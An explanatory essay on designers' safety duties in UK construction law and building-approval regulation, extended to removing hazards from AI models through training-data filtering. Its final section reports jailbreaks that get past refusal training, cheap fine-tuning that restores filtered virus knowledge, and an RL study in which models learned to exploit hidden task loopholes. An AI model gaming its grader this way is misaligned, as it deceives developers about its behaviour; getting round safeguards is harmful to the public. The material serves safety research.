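The 2007 regulations gave the coordinating job to a "CDM coordinator". According to Desbordes and Moore, a 2012 evaluation found that clients often appointed coordinators too late and gave them too few resources, and that many coordinators were not properly part of the project team. In 2015 the government therefore replaced them with principal designers, who were meant to have real influence over the design. An industry paper, *CDM 20 20 vision changing the culture* (2021), reported that clients were increasingly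 making the appointment on time, but still commonly gave the role to someone who was not actively involved in the design.

### HSE's 2026 review

The regulations require periodic reviews. HSE's first review, published in 2020, recommended keeping the regulations, and its second, in 2026, did the same. Construction Management's *CDM 2015 ‘remains fit for purpose’, concludes HSE review* quotes HSE's finding that the regulations' overall objectives "are still being met". HSE accepted that there were gaps in compliance but did not think they justified changing the law.

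Gooding, in *CDM a decade on*, reports that many clients still appoint the principal designer immediately before construction starts, and that some of the people they appoint have taken a brief training course and offer a cheap service without adequate qualifications. Gooding runs a compliance firm that presumably competes with them, but the lawyers Desbordes and Moore have also dealt with numerous cases of principal designers who did the job inadequately, typically because they lacked technical competence or design experience.

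Paperwork is another recurring complaint. People told HSE about generic text copied from one project to the next, health and safety files that were far too large, and risk information that had little to do with the building. A warning about a fragile roof light is of little use in a file too long for anyone to read. Many clients also believe that they can delegate their legal duties entirely. Since the Building Safety Act 2022, there have been two roles called "principal designer", one for the safety duties under the CDM Regulations and another for compliance with building regulations.

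HSE plans to respond with clearer guidance on clients' duties and on the competence that principal designers need, according to Designing Buildings' *CDM 2015 principal designer duties*. Guidance may well help clients who don't know the rules, but it is less likely to fix late appointments, because a client who appoints a principal designer a week before construction starts has still met the legal deadline. Setting a firm earlier deadline would have required HSE to change the regulations.

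### Machinery makers in Australia

For *Safe Design and Construction of Machinery* (2015), Elizabeth Bluff interviewed people at 66 Australian firms that designed and made machinery, and examined what the firms did about safety. Many had only a limited understanding of their legal duties. They had learned about safety mainly from experience, customers and other people in the trade.

Few of the firms dealt well with every hazard in their machines. A firm might guard one dangerous part carefully but overlook another, and some relied on warnings and instructions where they could have changed the machine. The firms sold to many workplaces, so a single oversight could endanger workers at many of them.

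Bluff's study suggests that some designers fail to comply because they don't know what the law requires, and that they haven't weighed the cost of a safer design. Higher fines would have little effect on a firm that has never heard of the duty. A customer who insists on a guard, or a technical standard that includes one, could have more.

### Who gets convicted

HASpod (2019), a company that sells support with the CDM Regulations, analysed HSE's public registers of convictions. Its analysis, updated in November 2023, lists 191 convictions under the 2015 regulations, grouped by the duty that the defendant broke.

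| Duty | Regulations | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Principal contractors' duties | 13 | 72 |
| Safety requirements for construction sites | 16–35 | 54 |
| Contractors' duties | 15 | 48 |
| Clients' duties | 4 and 6 | 14 |
| General duties | 8 | 1 |
| Safety plan and health and safety file | 12 | 1 |
| Principal designers' duties | 11 | 1 |
| Designers' duties | 9 | 0 |

In eight years, nobody was convicted under regulation 9, the main safety duty on designers. The general duties and those on plans and files also apply to some designers, so at most three of the 191 convictions were for breaches of duties that designers have. Even though a designer can fail to prevent an accident without breaking the law, that is very few given how many accidents researchers have linked to design.

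In HASpod's figures, a defendant who broke two regulations appears twice. The figures also leave out prosecutions under the 1974 Act and cases that inspectors settled with a formal notice, so some designers may have faced penalties that the table does not show. For example, HSE's *Two major companies sentenced over death of man killed by window falling* describes fines totalling £1.3 million for two companies involved in designing the windows of a London tower. In 2018 a 130 kg window fell from the 26th floor and killed Mick Ferris, a coach driver on his break.

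There is little sign of change since 2023. Wustemann's *CDM 2015* (2026) puts the total at more than 200 prosecutions. HSE's August bulletin for the industry, *Construction* (2026), grouped recent enforcement under headings such as roof work, demolition, vehicles and principal contractors. None was for designers, though one month's bulletin is only weak evidence.

### The missing pin: *R v Paul Wurth SA*

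The best-known prosecution of a designer, *R v Paul Wurth SA* (2000), failed. On 8 September 1997 Ralph Harrison was helping to install a conveyor at the Port Talbot steelworks in Wales when it fell and crushed him to death. The two latching devices that supported the conveyor should have had a locking pin, but the drawings the installers used did not show one. The Court of Appeal called the omission "an obvious mistake".

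Four companies were connected with the drawing. Cambrian Stone had ordered a plant to turn steelmaking waste into a kind of sand for the construction industry. Paul Wurth SA had agreed to design, supply and install it, and hired Fairport Engineering to convert its design into detailed drawings. Fairport ordered the conveyor from Universal Conveyor, which drew the latching devices without a pin. Fairport sent Universal's drawing to Paul Wurth for approval. Paul Wurth commented on the drawing but didn't mention the missing pin, and Universal then made the devices.

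Prosecutors charged the company Paul Wurth under regulation 13 of the 1994 regulations, the predecessor of today's regulation 9. Regulation 13 required a designer to ensure that "any design he prepares" was made with adequate regard to avoiding foreseeable risks. The trial judge indicated that he would tell the jury that this covered designs the company had arranged for others to prepare. Paul Wurth then changed its plea to guilty, and the judge fined it £60,000 and ordered it to pay £50,000 towards the prosecution's costs. The company appealed, arguing that the judge had misread the regulation.

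The regulations defined a designer as someone who prepared a design or arranged for a person under their control to prepare one. But the duty to avoid risks mentioned only designs that the designer "prepares". The prosecution asked the Court of Appeal to read the duty as covering both groups, arguing that it would otherwise lose much of its effect. The judges replied that they could not add words to the regulations.

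The case would have failed even on the wider reading. Paul Wurth had hired Fairport, and Fairport had chosen Universal. Under the regulations, a company that hired one firm and did not object when that firm passed the work to another had not "arranged" for the second firm to do it.

The prosecution's remaining argument was that Paul Wurth had helped to prepare the drawing by approving it. The drawing had Paul Wurth's name on it and was marked as the company's property. The judges decided that this was not enough and quashed the conviction. They would not stretch the word "prepares" beyond its ordinary meaning in a criminal offence, and they noted that the drafters of the regulations could have added "approve" or "adopt".

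The prosecution had also been muddled. Late in the appeal it argued that Universal had copied the mistake from a defective drawing that Paul Wurth supplied. When the judges asked to see the drawing, the prosecution's barrister produced one that included provision for a pin.

The judgment exposed a gap in the regulations that extended well beyond Paul Wurth's case. Employees draw most designs, so a design firm could now argue that it had only arranged for its staff to prepare them and did not owe the duty. Later in 2000 the government amended the regulations so that a firm's duties covered designs prepared by its employees and by others under its control.

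It is less clear that the amendment would have covered Paul Wurth itself, because Universal worked for Fairport and may not have been under Paul Wurth's control. The definition of a designer still does not mention approval. But if a client today appointed a company in Paul Wurth's position as principal designer, the company would have to ensure that the other designers met their duties, and would find it much harder to defend approving a drawing without noticing the missing pin.

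### Two convictions of architects

Prosecutors have done better when the hazard was easy to see and it was clear who had designed the building. IBB Solicitors' *Companies fined after man's death* describes an accident in January 2005 that closely resembles the example of air conditioning on an office roof. David Cairns, 64, was working on an air-conditioning plant on top of a new building in Somerset. To reach the platform where the plant stood, he had to use a ladder at the edge of the flat roof. The parapet was too low to stop him falling, and he fell nine metres to the ground and died.

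The court fined Oxford Architects Partnership £120,000 and the construction firm £75,000, so it did not treat the design as a minor cause. The building was newly finished, so the architects would have been easy to trace. If Cairns had fallen twenty years later, investigators might have had to work out who had decided on the parapet, whether a later owner had altered it, and whether the firm still existed.

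HSE can prosecute designers before anyone dies, as it did with Paul Humphries Architects. The firm had designed a timber-frame extension to a care home in Devon and was also the principal designer. According to Cedrec's *Principal contractor and principal designer fined following multiple failures at care home*, the architects had failed to consider the risk that, during construction, fire would spread and injure or kill the vulnerable residents.

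HSM reports that the firm pleaded guilty in 2018 to breaching two duties under regulation 11: the general duty to plan, manage and monitor safety before construction, and the duty to identify foreseeable risks and eliminate or control them. It paid a £20,000 fine and £6,039 in costs. The court convicted the contractor, Coast & Country Construction, in its absence under the 1974 Act and fined it £150,000. HASpod lists a single conviction under regulation 11, with a £10,000 fine in May 2018, which is probably half of the architects' penalty.

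Mondaq's *HSE shine the spotlight on principal designers* reports that the case began with an HSE site inspection, and presents the case as part of an increased focus on principal designers. Inspectors wanted principal designers to show how they had managed safety before construction and worked with the principal contractor. Any resulting prosecutions are hard to find, and HASpod's list contains no other conviction under regulation 11 in the following five years.

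### Why prosecutors rarely charge designers

One possible explanation is that designers mostly obey the law. Projects also usually have several contractors, whose breaches can hurt someone the same day, so contractors would probably account for most convictions even under perfect enforcement. But this can't easily explain zero convictions under regulation 9, given the late appointments and poor competence reported in the surveys and HSE's own review.

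The time between the drawing and the injury is a better explanation. When a worker falls through a roof, the inspector can see that there was no net and knows who should have put one there. To build a case against the architect, the inspector has to find out what the architect knew years earlier, what alternatives there were and what they would have cost. Even HSE's accident researchers, who were not trying to prosecute anyone, had trouble finding the designers.

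Prosecuting a designer is even harder when many firms share responsibility. An architect may reply that the client refused to pay for a parapet, that the structural engineer objected to the weight, or that the contractor ignored the drawings. The reversed burden of proof in section 40 of the 1974 Act helps the prosecution only after it has charged the right firm and shown that the firm failed to meet a duty. The prosecution in *Paul Wurth* did not reach that stage. A prosecutor who already has a strong case against the contractor may decide that adding the designer will only make the trial longer and more likely to go wrong.

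Inspectors also spend their time on building sites, where they can prevent immediate accidents. By the time there is a site to visit, the main design decisions are usually final. An inspector can tell a contractor to put up a guard rail that afternoon, but moving the plant room to the ground might mean redesigning the building. Wustemann notes that resources for inspection and enforcement were also seriously reduced over the decade to 2025, which makes it harder to spare inspectors for design offices.

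Evans argues in *CDM 2015 review* that regulators and courts are becoming less willing to accept paperwork as proof of compliance and care more about whether someone actually controlled the risk. This change would be welcome, but it can affect designers only if someone examines their work.

Suppose, for illustration, that an architect believes leaving out a parapet carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £120,000 fine, the amount that Oxford Architects Partnership paid. The expected fine is £120. Architects have other motives for complying, since most care about people's safety and their own reputations, and some will worry about being sued. But a £120 expected fine does very little to help them persuade a reluctant client to spend £20,000 on one.

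### What inspections can achieve

There is good evidence that workplace inspections can prevent injuries. California's workplace safety regulator chose some inspections at random from lists of workplaces in high-hazard industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) used this to compare similar workplaces that differed mainly in whether they had been inspected.

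One study matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The study found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. Because the regulator chose which workplaces to inspect at random, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of accident rates before and after a new law.

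The study covered inspections of employers and did not test designer duties. An employer could repair a guard or change a procedure soon after a visit, and its own workers would then have fewer injuries. If an inspector persuaded an architect to raise a parapet, the benefit would go to other firms' employees years later and would never appear in the architect's injury records.

The result shows that an inspector's visit can change what a firm does without putting it out of business, and that may be true of design firms too. But a design inspector would need different skills, because the hazard would exist only on a drawing and the inspector would have to judge whether a safer alternative was reasonably practicable. Officials make similar judgments in places where a regulator must approve a design before construction starts.

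## What happens when a regulator must approve the design before work starts?

The CDM Regulations do not require anyone to approve a design before work starts. Since October 2023, England has had stricter rules for tall residential buildings, which require a regulator to check and approve the design before work starts. The rules are a response to the fire at Grenfell Tower.

### Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of flats in west London. A refurbishment completed in 2016 covered it in panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire on the fourth floor reached the panels and spread up the outside of the building, killing 72 people.

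The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that all the deaths were avoidable. It blamed the government, the council, the organisation that managed the tower, the companies that made the materials and those that certified them. It also blamed the architect, Studio E, the principal contractor, Rydon, and the cladding subcontractor, Harley.

The Inquiry's final report, published in 2024, found that everyone involved in choosing the cladding thought somebody else was responsible for making sure it was safe. Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* quotes the report as calling this a "merry-go-round of buck-passing". Harley paid too little attention to fire because it expected the other firms, and ultimately the council's building inspectors, to deal with any problem. The fire engineers never finished their fire safety strategy.

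Councils, or private inspectors hired by the client, already checked building work against the building regulations, but this check failed. Builders could usually start before anyone had approved the plans. The CDM Regulations would not have made up for this, because regulation 9 does not protect people in their own homes.

### A second set of designer duties

The Building Safety Act 2022 created the Building Safety Regulator, which was at first part of HSE. *The Building Regulations etc. (Amendment) (England) Regulations 2023* gave designers a second set of duties. These apply to work on buildings of every height, except some minor work.

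A designer must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a building constructed to the design would comply with the building regulations, which require, for example, that external walls adequately resist the spread of fire. Unlike regulation 9, this duty does not require designers to look for a safer design once theirs complies with the building regulations. But an official can more easily check a design against the building regulations than judge whether the designer could reasonably have removed another hazard.

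Several of the duties address the way the Grenfell firms relied on one another. Someone who designs only part of a building must consider other design work that directly relates to it and report any concerns to the principal designer. Designers must be competent and must refuse work beyond their skills. Anyone who hires a designer must take reasonable steps to check the designer's competence and, for a tall building, must also ask about serious sanctions in the previous five years. These sanctions include a public inquiry's finding that the designer's conduct led to a death.

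The client must appoint a principal designer for these duties too, and can choose the CDM principal designer. For a tall building, the client must make this appointment before applying for approval, whereas the CDM deadline is the start of construction. The earlier deadline is an improvement, but the application must include detailed plans, so a client could still appoint the principal designer after most of the design work is finished.

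### The three gateways

The rules for tall buildings generally cover those at least 18 metres or seven storeys high with at least two homes, as EconoTimes' *UK Opens Building Safety Review as Housing Delivery Faces Scrutiny* (2026) explains. They also cover the design and construction of hospitals and care homes of that height. A new building must pass three approval points, called gateways. At the first, the local planning authority consults the regulator about fire safety before granting planning permission. The second comes before building work starts, and the third before residents move in.

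CMS's *New High Risk Buildings approval regime comes into force* (2023) calls the second gateway a "hard stop". *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* set out the procedure:

1. The client applies in writing, naming the principal designer and principal contractor. The application must include plans that show compliance with the building regulations, a fire and emergency file, and a declaration that the people involved are competent. It must also explain how the team will control changes to the design and report safety problems.
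2. The regulator checks that the application is complete. If it isn't, the regulator declares it invalid and gives reasons.
3. The regulator consults the fire authority, which normally has 15 working days to reply, and sometimes the sewerage company.
4. The regulator decides within 12 weeks of receiving the application, unless the client agrees in writing to a longer period.
5. If the regulator approves, the client gives at least five working days' notice before work starts.

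The regulator must approve the application unless it has a specified reason to refuse, such as a design that would break the building regulations or team procedures that would break the rules on competence or changes. It can also refuse an application that lacks detail, so the applicant must show that the design complies. Section 40 of the 1974 Act also makes defendants justify their decisions, but only after a prosecution has begun, and usually after someone has been hurt.

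The regulator can approve a flawed application with requirements, if the client agrees, instead of rejecting it. For example, it might let work begin but bar the builders from passing a certain point until it has approved a missing document. A client can also apply for one stage of the work at a time. If the regulator misses the 12-week deadline, the client still cannot start, because approval takes effect only when the regulator gives notice of it.

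The regulator does not check compliance with regulation 9 of the CDM Regulations at the second gateway. Even for a tall building, nobody officially approves the design as safe for the people who will construct it.

### The regulator's record

The regulator usually takes much longer than 12 weeks to approve an application. Housing Today (2026) reports that in August 2025 the median approval time for new buildings was 43 weeks, and the approval rate was 39%. The table gives figures for the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, from the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026). Remediation means repairs to existing buildings, such as replacing dangerous cladding.

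| Type of work | Decisions | Approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 42 | 95% | 20 weeks |
| Remediation | 122 | 93% | 32 weeks |
| Internal refurbishment | 218 | 91% | 30 weeks |
| NHS buildings | 21 | 86% | 20 weeks |

Decisions on new buildings have therefore become more than twice as fast, though the 20-week figure may exclude the slowest cases. Between April and June 2026 the regulator reported a separate median of 32 weeks for complex new buildings. Some refurbishment decisions have been much quicker. By spring 2026, processing these applications in batches had produced 82 decisions at a median of 11 weeks, according to Construction Management's *Building Safety Regulator reports strong gateway 2 approval numbers* (2026).

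The official approval rates also look better than they should, because they leave out applications that the regulator declared invalid or the client withdrew. From April to June, the regulator approved 33 applications for new buildings, rejected 4, and recorded 17 as invalid or withdrawn (Building Safety Regulator, 2026). The official approval rate was 89%, but it falls to 61% if invalid and withdrawn applications are counted. For internal refurbishment, it falls from 73% to about 32%. Some of the unsuccessful clients will have corrected their applications and tried again.

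### Poor applications or a slow regulator?

The Building Safety Regulator puts much of the blame on applicants. Its *Building control approval application data January 2026* (2026) describes invalid applications as "lacking basic detail". By November the regulator was reporting that well-prepared applications went through about 50% faster than poor ones. According to FIS (2026), 300 applications were invalid or withdrawn between 11 May and 1 August 2026, equal to 47% of the number received.

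This is good evidence that many applications are poor, but it does not fully explain the delays. Between April and June 2026, the regulator took a median of 6 weeks to reject an application for a new building and 22 weeks to approve one, so the longer waits were generally for applications that eventually passed. The regulator spent some of that time waiting for applicants to answer questions. Applicants may also have struggled to find out what the regulator wanted. The Construction Index's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee* (2025) reports that a House of Lords committee found in December 2025 that the regulator's guidance was not clear enough. In June 2026, the regulator was still publishing new guidance on the level of detail it expected.

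The other explanation is that the regulator had too few experts and organised them badly. It originally assembled a team of specialists from different organisations for each application. In August 2025 a new Innovation Unit began handling new buildings instead, and the median approval time roughly halved within a year, although the legal requirements stayed the same. The regulator still depends heavily on outsiders, who made up 220 of the 335 people working on applications in the last full week of June 2026. A regulator can check designs only as fast as it can find people who understand them, and this would also limit how fast one could approve AI models before release.

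Applicants were gaining experience over the same period, so the new unit may not be the only cause of the improvement. The rise in the approval rate is even harder to interpret, because it could reflect better applications, more help from the regulator or a more lenient standard. Approval with requirements also contributed. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* (2025) reports that many approvals up to 24 November 2025 used this route. It avoids delaying a whole project over one missing document, but it leaves some of the checking until after construction has begun.

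The scheme also covers a lot of minor work. Internal refurbishment accounted for 952 of the 1,505 applications in progress at the end of June 2026, and for nearly all the invalid or withdrawn ones. The Lords committee recommended taking smaller works out of the process. That would free specialists to examine whole buildings, where a mistake could endanger far more people.

For new buildings, how the regulator was organised seems to have been the larger problem, because approvals sped up so much after it reorganised. For internal refurbishment, poor applications explain more of the delay, though a process designed for tower blocks may be too demanding for small contractors.

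### Reorganisation

The government announced new leadership and more money for the regulator in June 2025. At the end of January 2026 it moved the regulator out of HSE and into a new body under the housing ministry, according to the UK Government's *Annual Report February 2026* (2026). Lord Young of Cookham complained that the House of Commons had dealt with the move in 12 minutes, the day before the Lords committee published its report (Hansard, *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)*, 2025). The regulator had already made a record number of decisions in November 2025, so the move cannot have started the improvement.

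It is meant to be a step towards the single construction regulator that the Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended, which would combine functions now spread across several bodies. The government accepted the recommendation in principle and consulted on its plans until March 2026. It expects to introduce legislation when Parliament has time and to establish the regulator in 2028 or 2029.

The existing scheme may change. In December 2026 the government opened an independent review led by Jennifer Rubin. The review will consider the gateways, the types of building they cover and whether the costs are proportionate to the risk. Her final report is due by September 2027.

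### Cost and housebuilding

Delay is expensive for a developer that has borrowed money to buy land. A developer that owes £20 million at 8% interest, for example, pays about £31,000 a week. If approval takes 20 weeks instead of the statutory 12, the delay adds about £250,000. At the August 2025 approval time of 43 weeks, it would have added about £950,000. The loan is invented, and these estimates exclude the cost of preparing the application and keeping a construction team waiting.

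The Lords committee warned that delays put the government's target of 1.5 million new homes by 2029 at risk, according to Specification Online's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords Committee* (2025). The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data October 2025* (2025) shows 152 applications for new buildings in progress on 1 October 2025, covering 33,670 homes. By November 2026 there were 183, covering 39,843 homes, even though the regulator was making decisions much faster. Part of the reason was that developers rushed to apply before a new levy on housebuilding took effect on 1 October 2026. Applications rose from 17 in July to 64 in September, then fell to 6 in October.

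Developers face other obstacles besides approval. By November 2026, they had started work on 24,689 of the homes that had passed the second gateway but not on another 24,833. The regulator had approved only 9,453 homes in the previous 12 weeks, so at least 15,000 of the unstarted homes had been approved more than 12 weeks earlier. Their developers may have been short of finance, buyers or contractors. The gateway has clearly delayed housebuilding, but we cannot tell from these figures how many more homes England would have had without it.

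### Why the effect on safety is still unknown

By 1 November 2026, three years after the rules took effect, no new building that had passed the second gateway had reached final assessment at the third. Nobody can therefore yet study the safety of a finished new tower built under the scheme.

Deaths will be a poor measure of whether the gateways work. Fires like the one at Grenfell are so rare that decades could pass without one under either the old system or the new. England also banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new tall blocks of flats in 2018, so a decline in cladding fires would not show that the gateways worked.

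The delays also prolong a safety risk, because residents of buildings with dangerous cladding have to live with it while they wait for permission to remove it. In November 2026 the regulator had 292 remediation applications in progress, covering 23,479 homes. Remediation applications made in 2026 were taking 22 to 26 weeks, compared with an overall median of 32, but the 2026 figure understates the wait because it leaves out the slowest applications, which had not yet received a decision.

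Researchers could count the hazards that the second gateway removed, without waiting for a fire, if the regulator published its reasons for rejecting designs and recorded what designers changed in their drawings before it approved them. They would need the reasons because the regulator may reject a design for a staircase that would fill with smoke, or only because the client left out a document.

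## Can the hazards of an AI model be removed before it is released?

A developer can remove some hazards before releasing a model, mainly powers to act that the model does not need and narrow kinds of dangerous knowledge. For most other hazards, it can only make harm less likely or manage the risk that remains. An algorithm sets the model's weights, so the developer has no drawing to correct as an architect does. Its design decisions are instead its choices of the text the model learns from, the behaviour that training rewards, and often the tools and permissions that come with the finished system.

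### Eliminate, reduce and control

Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer customers' questions. One customer might ask it how to make a virus more infectious, and another might trick it into paying money out of somebody else's account. The developer could have eliminated the first hazard by leaving the relevant virology out of the training data. The bank can eliminate the second by giving the system no access to payments. Much like moving the air-conditioning units off the roof, this removes the hazard however the model behaves.

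If the hazard has to stay, the developer can reduce the risk by training the model to behave better. In refusal training, for example, the model learns from dangerous requests paired with refusals, but the dangerous knowledge may remain in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports the argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. People can sometimes get past the wrapper with a jailbreak, a request worded so that the model answers anyway.

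Controls manage how people use a model without changing the model itself. A common one is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories and can block a dangerous request or answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built one for nuclear topics with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts. A developer can also restrict a model to vetted customers or publish rules for using it.

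| Measure | Step in the British order | Nearest level of NIOSH's hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave dangerous material out of training | Eliminate | Elimination |
| Withhold a tool or permission | Eliminate | Elimination |
| Train the model to refuse or behave better | Reduce | Substitution |
| Block dangerous requests and answers | Control | Engineering controls |
| Restrict access to vetted users | Control | Administrative controls |
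| Publish instructions and rules | Control | Administrative controls |

Personal protective equipment has no good equivalent, because the people a model harms may never have used it.

The table's middle rows are open to dispute. A classifier needs no effort from the user, so it resembles a guard on a machine. It also makes harm less likely, so it could count as reducing the risk, but the table classes it as controlling the risk. HSE and CITB disagree about a high parapet in much the same way. Refusal training counts as substitution only if it produces a less dangerous model. If the "wrapper" account is right, the developer has only put a cover over the old hazard, and a good classifier might protect people better.

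*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) raises a more basic objection, arguing that technical choices about a model cannot by themselves make an AI system safe. It uses the engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to an accident under worst-case conditions. By that definition, knowledge of virology in a model's weights is not a hazard until someone who would misuse it can access it.

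One of Dobbe's examples is a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. US investigators found that the car's system could not identify the lorry, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Better image recognition would have fixed only the first problem.

Dobbe is right that no developer can make a model safe for every possible use, and this is a good reason to give deployers duties too. But it does not excuse developers from dealing with the hazards they can change. An architect cannot make a roof safe for every cleaner, but still has duties alongside the cleaner's employer.

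### How filtering works

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, when it learns from huge collections of text. Removing knowledge afterwards is difficult. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, but a small amount of fine-tuning usually brings the knowledge back. Developers can avoid this problem by filtering out the dangerous text before pretraining begins.

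O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could help someone develop a weapon. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the words and stayed in without further checks.
2. A classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the rest and rejected those that seemed dangerous.

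The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on the original. The strictest filter used only the word list and deleted every document it caught, about one in twelve. A milder filter used the classifier in the final stage of pretraining, where it rejected about one document in twenty.

In the harder of two test formats, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on dangerous biology, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best existing methods.

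The filter used less than 1% of the computation used for training. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, which would cost around $11,500 at $4 per chip per hour. That is a very cheap safety measure by the standard of reasonable practicability. The larger drawback may be that the filter removes harmless science along with the dangerous text.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a "medium" model whose size they did not give. Its score on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing, which they describe as a 33% reduction. They found no significant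 loss in other subjects.

Their results also show that a filter can do better in a preliminary test than on real training data. The classifier that was best at recognising dangerous documents in the test did not help when the team added it as a second check on the real data. The trained model's score on dangerous subjects even rose slightly, probably because another AI model had written the test documents, which differed from real ones. A developer therefore has to test the trained model as well as the filter.

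### Finer filters and removable modules

Deleting whole documents can discard a lot of harmless text, since a long article on farming might contain one dangerous sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping the rest of biology.

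The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering became more effective as they grew. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents instead gave a figure of about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions and slightly worse than normal in biology.

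Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, despite the worry that a model may need to understand a dangerous subject to recognise when to refuse. After refusal training, a model trained with medical tokens filtered out refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, and it did not start refusing ordinary requests. A model trained on filtered documents did worse, often refusing ordinary requests as well as medical questions.

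A filter also removes the knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this, called GRAM, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added a small module to the model for each sensitive subject and arranged training so that knowledge of virology, for example, collected mainly in the virology module. A developer can delete that module from the public version and keep it in the version for a vetted laboratory.

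In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. Training one model with four modules took a fifth of the computation of training five separately filtered models. GRAM also worked better than filtering when the training text was poorly labelled. When half of the text had no labels, the filtered models still predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as a normal model does after 85% of its training. With GRAM the figure was 60%, which is still far from complete removal.

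GRAM is still experimental. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used it in any Claude model and may never do so. Filtering is more widely used, but developers disclose little about it. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for a model whose weights it published. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

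### How easily can someone undo it?

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Such models speed up biological research but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving virus proteins out of the training data.

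The filter mainly affected the models' knowledge of viruses. The models predicted the effects of mutations better as they grew. For viral proteins, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, but for other proteins they improved 99% as much. Most of the lost knowledge of viruses was about one family, the retroviruses, and the filter had much less effect on some other families.

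Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that the collection of dangerous-biology text and test questions they relied on was part of a project that cost more than $200,000. They expect that gathering good material would be a bigger obstacle than paying for computers. This is a fair defence for knowledge that only experts can assemble, but it is weaker for viral proteins, because anyone can download their sequences from public databases.

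Filtering comes closest to eliminating the hazard when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and nobody else can retrain the model. If the developer publishes the weights, others can retrain the model, so filtering only makes misuse harder.

The knowledge can also come back without retraining. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. A filtered model with a web browser could find the passage itself. The extra danger is limited, since a person who can use the model's browser can usually search the web too. But a capable model may explain what it finds to someone who would not have understood it.

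### Why filtering does not suit general skills

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on domains of knowledge than on behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts appear in only a small share of documents, so deleting those documents removes the facts.

Programming is different because a model learns it from millions of examples, and what it learns from each one helps with the others. Finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to break in. A developer who removed enough code from the training data to prevent hacking would probably have a model that could not program, and few customers would want it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists separating offensive hacking from cyber defence as an unsolved problem.

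GRAM's cybersecurity module isn't much evidence that developers can separate hacking from ordinary programming. The module learned from research papers on cybersecurity, while the rest of the model still learned ordinary programming. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted cybersecurity text, not whether it could break into a computer. They accept that there may be no method that works when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

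*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that even in virology, the same facts can help people make both vaccines and biological weapons. It proposes keeping the hazardous sentences but placing a marker in front of each, so that the model can learn to refuse dangerous questions and still answer harmless ones. In the terms of construction law, this method is meant to reduce the risk rather than eliminate the hazard.

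Filtering can even backfire with behaviour such as rudeness, which requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which researchers removed abusive text from the training data. After safety training, the models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on that text.

### Harmful behaviour that nobody specified

In the cases so far, the developer knew what it wanted to remove. Other hazards appear during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The model attempts tasks, a grader (often an automatic program) scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developer chooses the tasks and the grader but does not specify how the model should succeed.

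In a well-known example, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. Language models can pick up worse habits. The experiments in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* gave models four kinds of task, each with a hidden loophole, and the models often learned to exploit it without being told to.

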